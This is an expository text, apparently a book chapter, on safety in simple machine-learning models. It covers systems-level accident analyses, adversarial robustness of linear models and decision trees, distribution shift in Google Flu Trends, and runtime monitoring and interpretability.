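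Almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control, so the fact that STAMP fits so many accidents is weak evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if analysts using STAMP found hazards in advance that other analysts missed. Leveson reports that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools are only beginning.

### Two disasters without a large learned model

In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues draw on two disasters that fit Leveson's account well and did not involve a large learned model: the 2010 Flash Crash and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

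The US regulators' report on the Flash Crash highlighted a program that an investment fund was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute would be 900. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth and the volume rose to 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, although there were no more real buyers than before. This rule is even simpler than the lender's formula. Other analysts dispute how much the program contributed to the crash, but it is a clear example of a rule that looks harmless on its own and becomes dangerous among other traders.

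Hendrycks and colleagues use the 737 MAX to argue that competition can lead companies to take shortcuts on safety. Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Engineers had written this software's rules rather than training it on data.

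These examples show that a system can fail disastrously without a large learned model. Such a model may still add new dangers, but much of the explanation for both failures lies outside any single program, in how traders' programs interacted and in Boeing's relations with its inspectors.

### Real accidents and the 2016 list

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) test this view on machine learning cases. They match three of the five problems on the 2016 list with real events and ask what the list leaves out.

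The paper's example for safe exploration is companies that collect training data by driving automated cars on public roads. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Florida in 2016. Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, also found problems with how people supervised the cars. Uber's operator had been looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of operators' behavior but "rarely did so", and the board named an inadequate safety culture as the cause. The Tesla driver could override the car but relied too much on it, and the car's steering-wheel check of the driver's attention did not work well. Both cars had human supervision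 and a way to interrupt the system, which are standard safety measures, but people did not use them effectively.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The plaintiffs objected that Netflix had exposed private records of what people watched. On the 2016 list, side effects come from what a system does as it pursues its objective, but this harm came from data the company released to get a better model. Raji and Dobbe add other harms that arise in building a system, such as badly paid work labelling disturbing images. They also point out that a company may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. The 2016 definition of an accident does not cover this, since it requires a result that the designer did not expect.

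Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer treatment adviser that IBM built with its Watson system for the MD Anderson Cancer Center. The hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. This made its advice too general and slow to change. When regulators approved one new drug on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The programme ended without any physician trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

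Raji and Dobbe conclude that the list neglects mistakes in ordinary engineering work, such as integration and maintenance. They also argue that its problems come from theory, when researchers should derive them from real cases. Finally, they object that its standard for judging systems is what the designers intended, which leaves out the people affected and their ability to object.

These are good reasons to widen an investigation, but the paper is a short workshop contribution and its cases were chosen to match the list, so it cannot show how often the main cause lies outside the model. Its conclusion that safety measures failed because of people also depends on where the investigators stopped. The woman in Tempe might have survived if managers had checked on their operators, or if the software had recognised her.

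A broader sample supports the idea that accidents have many causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, classified 41 incidents from a public database and found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. However, they considered only technical causes and marked about half of all their classifications as potential. They plan to add other perspectives because they think safe design also requires organisational processes.

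### What a model cannot know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to large language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by examining a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is in the web page or attachment. Because the model that writes the email has no access to that content, it could be sure of refusing every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

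The same difficulty applies to disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased reluctance to get vaccinated 50 times as much as false ones did.

They therefore recommend placing most defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They would also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what existing tools make possible. Red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from a model, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little reason to look for misuse it cannot prevent.

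Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. It applies to the lender because the formula lacks information about the consequences of a refusal. The formula receives only three facts about an applicant, so it cannot give more weight to an error that will cause someone to lose a house. The lender has to consider those consequences when it sets the cut-off and arranges appeals.

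They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse such requests. They originally made another exception for intimate images created without consent, but withdrew it because a model cannot verify whether the person in the image consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which restricts users much less than blocking all emails would. Whether to put a safeguard in the model therefore depends partly on how much legitimate use it would prevent.

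The phishing argument is also weaker for agents. A model that only writes the email lacks the context to recognize an attack, but an agent that also builds the false login page and collects the passwords has most of that context. Its refusal could stop an attack without affecting ordinary emails.

### The case for working on the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. On this view, choosing the right place takes judgement, and ruling one out in advance does not help. Other technologies support this view. People can misuse aircraft and medicines, but regulators still check that the aircraft can fly and that the medicine is not poisonous at the normal dose.

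Engineers who take a system-wide approach also need to know a lot about the components. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) assumes that learned components will always make errors and that the rest of the system must allow for them. For example, if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until it can. This works only if the vision system signals that it is uncertain, so the National Academies conclude that learned components must provide well-calibrated estimates of their uncertainty. Each component should also have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and engineers should test whether it relies on misleading clues, as one model did when it used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

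A lender faces a simpler version of this problem. It might send every applicant with an estimated risk between 15% and 25% to a clerk because it considers these the doubtful cases. If the model estimates 40% for people whose true risk is 20%, the clerk never sees them, so an error in the model causes a safeguard outside it to fail.

Leveson's theory allows for such work, since STAMP includes component failures among the things a system has to control. The size of a model can matter too. Leveson attributes many recent accidents to systems too complex for their designers to foresee how the parts will interact. In simpler systems, she writes, engineers could find the undesired interactions by analysis and testing. A lender can come close to doing this for a formula with three inputs, but not for an agent that can use a web browser. In the system view, size is therefore one influence on how well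 people can control a system, but it does not determine whether safety research applies.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was simple in the sense that its task was narrow. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score how likely each application was to be incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand without being told why the model had selected them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

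Much of the financial damage came after the selection. The tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution could have to repay the whole allowance. For example, a family that received €12,000 in a year and could not account for €300 might owe the full €12,000. If officials decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, the family could not get the usual instalment plan. Administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many fell deeply into debt.

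A parliamentary committee found in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

The harm did not depend on the model. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families whose allowances the authority stopped during a fraud investigation into a childminding agency. These families all had a connection to the agency, so no risk score was needed to select them. In Leveson's terms, parents had no effective way to correct what officials believed about them, and the courts failed to control the authority as they should have.

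Researchers in the four areas would have caught some of this. Robustness researchers would probably have missed it, since nobody attacked the model and it could discriminate on ordinary applications. Alignment researchers might have questioned the target, because an incorrect form is a poor stand-in for fraud. But a better target would not have changed the rule that turned a €300 gap into a €12,000 debt, because that rule was part of the law and its enforcement.

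Monitoring had the best chance of detecting the problem. An auditor could have compared how often the model flagged correct applications from Dutch and non-Dutch parents, and a large difference would have been a warning. But to know which applications were correct, the auditor would have relied on the verdicts of the same authority that treated small errors harshly.

The 2021 definition of systemic safety covers only research that applies machine learning, so it includes less of the rest of the case than the name suggests. For the Dutch tax authority, such research might mean a program to detect intruders in its database, or better forecasts for ministers. The families needed repayments in proportion to the error, an exception for hardship, reasons for each decision and a court prepared to intervene, none of which requires machine learning. The definition leaves out much of what matters for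 a simple model, whose surroundings may be more dangerous than its parameters. A definition based on where the hazard lies, whatever the remedy, would include these needs.

The nationality indicator, however, was a property of the model. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs could have found the indicator and removed it before the model scored any families. This would have removed one source of discrimination from the selection, though it would not have changed the repayment rules.

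## Robustness in linear models and decision trees

To test whether a model withstands attack, a researcher can ask how far someone has to change an input before the verdict changes. By a common definition, which Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, apply to decision trees, a model $f$ is robust at an input $x$ if

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{whenever } |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

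Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th input, so an attacker may change every input at once but none by more than $\epsilon$. The definition does not depend on what is inside $f$, so robustness to attack means the same for the lender's formula as for an image network, though it is easier to check for some models than for others.

### Many small changes to a linear model

If an attacker changes each of the $n$ inputs of a linear model, such as the lender's formula, by $\delta_i$, the score $z$ changes by

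$$\Delta z = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n$$

Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, which makes it $\epsilon|w_i|$. The attacker can choose every $\delta_i$ separately, so the largest possible increase is

$$\Delta z_{\max} = \epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

Reversing all the signs gives an equally large decrease.

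In a linear model whose weights all have size 0.1, an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.05 can shift the score by at most 0.005 per input. If the score starts at 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, an attacker with ten inputs to change can lower it by only 0.05. With a thousand inputs, the attacker can lower it by 5, to −3, and the probability drops to about 5%. The prediction can flip once the model has more than about 400 inputs. If each of the thousand inputs were instead off by 0.05 in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.16.

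*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this derivation to argue that tiny changes can fool image classifiers because deep networks behave too much like linear models. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. The paper also reports an attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images in which the attack had shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read such images easily.

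Later evidence counts against linearity as the explanation for deep networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an ordinary image and its attacked version lie on different pieces. The networks were also less linear in the direction of attack than in a random direction. The derivation for linear models is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not linearity explains the vulnerability of deep networks.

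The lender's formula has too few inputs for small changes to add up to much. Suppose applicants can understate their debts by 5% of a year's income and overstate their time in the job by half a year without being caught, but can't hide missed payments, which the lender takes from its own records. The score then falls by at most $2.5 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.175$. If the lender refuses everyone above 20%, only people whose true figures give an estimate between 20% and about 23% can get a loan by misstating them.

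Developers can also build the worst case into training. For a logistic regression, they subtract $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights from the score in favour of the right answer, and then calculate the loss as usual. The benefit is limited because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a shallow linear model cannot stay constant near each training example while giving different answers to different examples, whereas a network with a hidden layer can, at least in principle. When they trained a network for reading digits on attacked images, its error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

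### Spam filters

Real attackers targeted linear models long before this research on images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer changes messages in response to the filter, and the filter is designed to account for those changes in advance. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. It tested this attack on two types of filter, including a maximum entropy model, which is logistic regression when there are two classes. By adding 150 words or fewer, a spammer could get half of the blocked messages past either filter. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones got through, 30 words were enough.

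The arithmetic is the same as for images, since each added word moves the score a little towards "legitimate". The limit on the attacker is different, because the message must still sell something but it doesn't matter if a person notices the extra words. A filter with one weight per word is easy to read, but this also helps a spammer who obtains the weights choose the most effective words.

### Inputs that lie beside a split

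Decision trees fail differently from linear models because their estimates change only when an input crosses a threshold. Suppose the lender's tree splits applicants with several missed payments at debts of 35%, and the default rate is 45 in 100 above the split and 25 in 100 below it. If an applicant's debts fall from 35.1% to 34.9%, the estimated risk of default drops by 20 percentage points. The same change moves the logistic regression's estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. But an applicant who owes 60% could understate the debts by 20 points without changing the tree's estimate.

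*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how ordinary training can produce fragile splits. In its illustration, the most accurate split of ten points on a graph classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to the split that an attacker can get all of them misclassified by moving them slightly. Another split classifies seven correctly, and those seven stay correct under any change the attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training chooses the first split because it counts correct answers and ignores how far the points are from the split.

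Their method instead looks for the split with the best result after an attack. An attack could put any point within $\epsilon$ of a cut-off on either side of it. Trying every arrangement of these points would take too long, so for boosted trees the method compares four cases: the points stay where they are, all move to the left, all move to the right, or all swap sides. It scores each cut-off by the worst of the four cases and chooses the cut-off with the best score.

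Chen and colleagues tested single trees on three small data sets, and ensembles built with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on eleven data sets. They rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and attacked cases that the model had classified correctly. They measured the size of an attack by the largest change it made to any one input. The table gives the average size of the smallest change that fooled the model, using an attack that finds this minimum exactly.

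| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Single tree, diabetes | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| XGBoost, diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| XGBoost, cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
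| XGBoost, digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

Robust training made every model in the table harder to fool, but its effect on accuracy varied. The single tree's drop in accuracy on the diabetes data was only about nine of 154 test cases, so it may be partly due to chance. The drop on the cod-rna data is much better established, because that test set has more than 270,000 cases.

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced a faster method called GROOT, which uses a formula instead of searching for the attacker's best move at each split. Users can specify how far and in which direction each input can change, and whether only one class of people will attack. This suits the lender, since applicants have a reason to understate their debts but not to overstate them, and they cannot alter the lender's own records.

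Vos and Verwer compared methods on 14 data sets, using trees at most four levels deep and letting an attacker change every input by up to 0.1. Under attack, ordinary trees were right in about 56% of cases on average and GROOT trees in about 77%. On a collection of 4,601 emails, the GROOT tree was right in 87% of cases and the ordinary tree in 34%, which is worse than random guessing. The ordinary tree was this vulnerable on the emails even though a four-level tree is small enough to read.

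### Exact answers and what they cost

Anyone can find a single tree's worst case by checking each leaf. The path to a leaf sets a range for some of the inputs, such as debts above 35%. If an attacker can move a case into the ranges of a leaf with a different prediction, the tree is not robust for that case. A tree with three levels of splits has at most eight leaves.

An ensemble is harder to check because the input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the number of possible leaf combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether an ensemble assigns a given class to any input is NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

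Kantchelian and his co-authors nonetheless found an exact method that often works in practice. They translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Each test in the trees becomes a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Constraints keep the tests consistent. If debts are below 30%, for example, they must also be below 35%.
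3. Further constraints select exactly one leaf in each tree, in agreement with the tests on the path to it.
4. The leaf values must add up to the opposite verdict.
5. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the original input that satisfies all of this.

If the solver finds a solution, it is the smallest successful attack. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that if the solver finds that no solution exists, there is no adversarial example for that input. A failed search by trial and error cannot establish this, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

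Kantchelian and colleagues used the method on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, compared with 1.5% for two logistic regressions. But the ensembles were the easiest models to fool, however the researchers measured the size of a change. This also suggests that linearity is not the only cause of adversarial examples, because a tree ensemble's output changes in steps. The comparison with the logistic regressions is reliable because the researchers found the exact smallest changes that fool those models too. They also tested a neural network, but with a search that may have missed smaller changes, so they may have overestimated its robustness.

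Chen and colleagues also tried to strengthen the boosted ensemble by adding attacked images at every stage of training, each with up to 28 of its 784 pixels altered. The new ensemble was the hardest of all to fool by altering a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original by making small changes to many pixels. They suggest this happened because the finished ensemble still included the earliest trees, which were trained before the later attacked images were added.

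More recent work confirms that robust tree ensembles are possible, but that the benefit depends heavily on the data. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on up to six data sets. On German credit records, an ordinary random forest had an accuracy of 73%, and 70% under attack, so there was little to gain from robust training. On a fraud data set, an ordinary forest and a GROOT forest both had an accuracy of 77% without an attack. Under attack, the ordinary forest fell to 10% and the GROOT forest to 76%, although the attack could change each input by at most about 0.00015.

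*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attacked tree ensembles that detect phishing and network intrusions, using a random search that needs only the model's scores. Retraining on attacked examples helped in some cases. In one comparison where it helped, accuracy was still only 32% when inputs could move by 0.167 and 7% when they could move by 0.3. Retraining on large changes also made a random forest less robust to moderate ones. Adding attacked examples is therefore less dependable than choosing splits with an attacker in mind.

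Exact checking can also be slow. Gerlach and colleagues report that its running time grows roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. In their main comparison, it took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set. For the strengthened ensemble of Kantchelian and colleagues, the solver had not finished after a day.

According to Gerlach and colleagues, exact checking is generally infeasible for the largest neural networks. Researchers can search for attacks, and finding one shows that the network is not robust at that input. They can also calculate a cautious bound within which no attack can succeed, and Chen and colleagues mention methods that do this for medium-sized networks. The size of the smallest attack that can succeed is somewhere between that bound and the size of the smallest attack anyone has found. The lender's formula has no such gap, because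 its worst case can be calculated exactly as a sum of three terms.

### Whether simpler models are more robust

People can know more about the robustness of a simple model, but this does not make the model more robust. Kantchelian and colleagues compared two logistic regressions that differed in how training limited the weights. The one that concentrated large weights on a few pixels is arguably simpler to read, but it was clearly easier to fool. Gerlach and colleagues found that random forests with deeper trees tended to be more fragile on the larger data sets, whereas the number of trees had no clear effect.

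Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, argue that how robust a model can be depends heavily on the data. They call a data set $r$-separated if any two examples with different outcomes are at least $2r$ apart, where distance again means the largest difference in any one input. On such data, a model can be accurate on every example and withstand any change smaller than $r$. If two borrowers have identical records but only one defaulted, no model can be right about both, whatever its size. Separating credit data from the company FICO required removing about a fifth of the records, partly because the data recorded only yes-or-no answers, which make different people look alike.

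Separation alone does not guarantee that a readable tree will be accurate. Moshkovitz and her colleagues prove that a tree with no errors on separated training data always exists, but that it may have to be very large. In their example, the answer depends on whether the number of inputs with a particular value is even or odd. With 20 inputs, a tree would need a size of more than 100,000 to be right just 60% of the time.

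They get a better result by assuming that a weighted sum can separate the classes with some margin. They can then construct a short risk score that is accurate and provably robust. A risk score is a checklist that gives points for conditions such as "aged 75 or over" and compares the total with a cut-off. They tested their method on 13 real data sets, most of which came fairly close to meeting the assumption. The method produced the smallest model on nine of them and the most robust on eleven.

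These results support simplicity less than they appear to. On the diabetes data, the method's risk score had about two conditions and was the most robust of the four models compared, but its accuracy was 65%, the same as that of a model that always gives the more common answer. Such a model is perfectly simple and robust, but it is useless. On a set of emails, the risk score had about six conditions and was right in 79% of cases, compared with 92% for an ordinary tree with more than 150 tests.

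The robustness measure can also be misleading. Six of the data sets contain only yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and trees place their cut-offs halfway between the two. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that this automatically gives trees a robustness of 0.5. An older type of risk score in the comparison looked far more fragile on these data, because many small fractional changes can add up in its total. But an attacker cannot make a fractional change to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a customer has been called before. For such data it makes more sense to count how many answers an attacker would have to falsify.

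### When the world changes

A model that withstands attacks may still fail when conditions change without an attacker. In CSET-funded research, a Stanford team evaluated more than 500 image models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on slightly different data and resistance to attack. Almost every change to the training improved only one measure. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on other data. This evidence concerns images, but the same separation probably applies to small models, because the worst-case sum describes how the formula responds to its inputs, while distribution shift can change what those inputs mean.

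Google Flu Trends is a well-known example. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, using the searches that people typed. In its original version, the formula had one input, the share of searches that were related to flu:

$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

$I$ is the share of visits, $Q$ is the share of searches, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the only parameters, so the formula is even smaller than the lender's. Google's method for choosing the input was much more complicated. It selected 45 searches from about 50 million candidates by how well they matched past flu seasons.

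Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported.

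Lazer and his co-authors blame both the choice of searches and changes in the world. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches would match past flu seasons by coincidence, for instance because they were also common in winter. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people to search for flu. An alarming news report could also lead healthy people to search for it. All of this could happen without anyone tampering with the data, and the formula's arithmetic was still correct. A limit on how far small changes in the input could move the estimate would not have revealed the problem, because the connection between searches and illness had changed.

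Having few parameters did not protect the system, but it made the error easy to correct. Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a projection from the CDC's own figures, which were about two weeks old. When Lazer and his co-authors combined the two sources, the average error fell to 0.23.

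## Monitoring when the model can be read

Comparing Google Flu Trends' estimates with official figures revealed an error that nobody could have found by reading its formula. This kind of comparison is monitoring in the four-area division, as is searching for unusual inputs, backdoors and unplanned abilities. Reading a model helps with some of these tasks, but others need information that the model does not contain.

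### Calibration when an illness becomes more common

Suppose a hospital uses a logistic regression to estimate each patient's chance of having a certain illness. At first, 10% of patients have it and the model is well calibrated, so one in five patients with an estimate of 20% is ill. An outbreak then causes label shift. The share of ill patients rises to 30%, but the mix of symptoms and test results stays the same among ill patients and among healthy ones.

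The correct estimate is easiest to find with odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. An estimate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds for patients in general have risen from 0.1/0.9 to 0.3/0.7, and by Bayes' rule each patient's odds must rise by the same factor:

$$\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9}\approx 3.86, \qquad 0.25\times 3.86\approx 0.96, \qquad \frac{0.96}{1+0.96}\approx 0.49$$

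The model still estimates a 20% chance of illness for these patients, but about 49% of them are now ill. Similarly, an estimate of 5% should now be 17%, and one of 50% should be 79%.

In a logistic regression, $z$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 3.86 adds 1.35 to $z$. The weights are still correct, and only the constant $b$, which hasn't changed since before the outbreak, is too low. A doctor who checked every coefficient would miss this, because the correct value of $b$ depends on how common the illness is, which can't be read from the formula.

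The area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of performance, would not reveal the problem either. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen healthy one. The estimates within each group have not changed, so the AUC stays the same.

The average estimate changes, but by too little. If ill patients get 40% on average and healthy ones 6.7%, the average for the whole hospital rises from 10% to about 17%, while the true share of ill patients is 30%. The average could also rise to 17% because more patients arrived with worrying symptoms, in which case the model might still be right. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital has to find out which patients were ill.

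Once the hospital knows this, it can add 1.35 to $b$. The same correction to the odds works for any model that produces probabilities, including a large neural network, so a simple model has little advantage here. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data than on typical data, and in this example even a very small formula has that difficulty. The lender is worse off than the hospital, because a loan can take years to fail and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

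### Confidence far from the data

A logistic regression has a boundary where $z=0$ and the estimate is 50%. If a case lies at a distance $d$ from this boundary, on the side where default is more likely, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert d}}, \qquad \lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}$$

As $d$ grows, $p$ moves closer to 1. For the lender's weights, $\lVert w\rVert$ is about 2.66, so the estimate is 93% at a distance of 1 and 99.5% at a distance of 2. Past borrowers are usually rarer far from the boundary, so the formula can give its highest estimates where there is the least data to support them.

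If a clerk enters the debts of the applicant with two missed payments as 40 instead of 0.40, the score becomes $z=-3+1.8+100-0.4=98.4$, which puts the chance of repayment below one in $10^{42}$. The decision tree would still give 45 in 100. Neither output indicates that the input is absurd.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to monitor models that interpret camera images and other sensor signals. The models learn from examples instead of a full specification, people cannot easily trace their predictions, the possible inputs are too many to test, and neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. The lender's formula avoids the tracing and testing problems, but it also learned from examples and can be confident about nonsense, as the calculation above shows.

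The lender can catch the typing error by comparing each input with the highest and lowest values among past borrowers. An unusual combination of ordinary values is harder to catch. Many past borrowers had no recorded debts and many had missed two payments, but few had both. If the debt database fails and returns zero for the same applicant, $z$ falls to −1.6 and the estimated risk to 17%. This is below the lender's 20% cut-off, so the applicant gets a loan that the correct figures would have ruled out.

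The lender could notice this by counting how many past borrowers had a similar combination of values. That is practical for three inputs but much harder for a million pixels. The lender could run the same check for a neural network with the same three inputs, so the advantage comes from having few, meaningful inputs, regardless of the model's size.

### Runtime monitoring

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it is in use. As Ferreira and colleagues describe it, a safety monitor detects when a system is violating a safety property and triggers a response. The monitor should be simple so that engineers can rely on it. If a factory robot must not hit people, the monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. A car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for another vehicle. A laser cannot distinguish the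 two, and engineers cannot write such a rule in terms of camera pixels. The lender's inputs are more like the laser reading, since people can write rules about them directly.

Research on runtime monitoring developed in separate communities, whose terms overlap. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes three kinds of monitor and illustrates them with a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The lender's checks in the table apply the paper's definitions.

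| Kind of monitor | What it looks for | Runway example | Possible check for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions for which the designers did not intend the system | An aircraft outside the permitted range of positions and angles | A business applying for a personal loan |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Inputs unlike the training data, although the conditions are permitted | An image with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges | Debts or combinations of values that no past borrower had |
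| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Signs in the model's internal values or output that it is making an error | Values in the network's last layer unlike those that accompany correct detections | An estimate close to the cut-off |

The ODD and OOD monitors work before the model runs, and the OMS monitor works while it runs or afterward. Just stating the intended conditions can expose unsuitable training data. Dario and colleagues checked an existing training set of 12,212 runway images against the permitted positions and angles, found that only 64% met them, and removed the rest before training.

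OMS monitoring has less information to use in a simple model. A network has many internal values, and an unusual pattern among them may indicate a mistake. The lender's formula has only $z$ and the terms that add up to it, and each term is an input multiplied by a weight. If the lender sent doubtful estimates to a clerk, the score of 98.4 from the typing error would be sent last because it would look the least doubtful.

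Some errors get past all three checks. If the lender's database has not recorded that a family repaid its debts, the family's application is still of a permitted type, its values still resemble those of past borrowers, and the estimate may still be far from the cut-off. Ferreira and colleagues point out that whether data are familiar does not always show whether they are safe, so they want researchers to judge monitors by how well the monitors detect wrong predictions. To detect errors caused by outdated records, the lender would need a second source, such as a recent bank statement.

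### Rudin's case for readable models

People can also inspect a model before they use it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models used for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable from the start. She objects to the common practice of building a black box and then training a second model to explain it. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or is kept secret because it is proprietary.

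Rudin's main objection is that the second model cannot be completely faithful to the first, since otherwise it could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users may not know when. It can also reach the same predictions as the black box in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

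Rudin also argues that a model with more inputs is more likely to be given a wrong one. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. For the lender's three inputs, it is about 3%. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

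Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and fitting the model again. This is a good reason to try a readable model first. It is weaker evidence about how often one will be good enough, because Rudin draws largely on projects she worked on herself.

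### Lipton's doubts about linear models

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. He notes that linear models can have very many inputs or heavily engineered ones, and that their weights can change with the choice of inputs. In his example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

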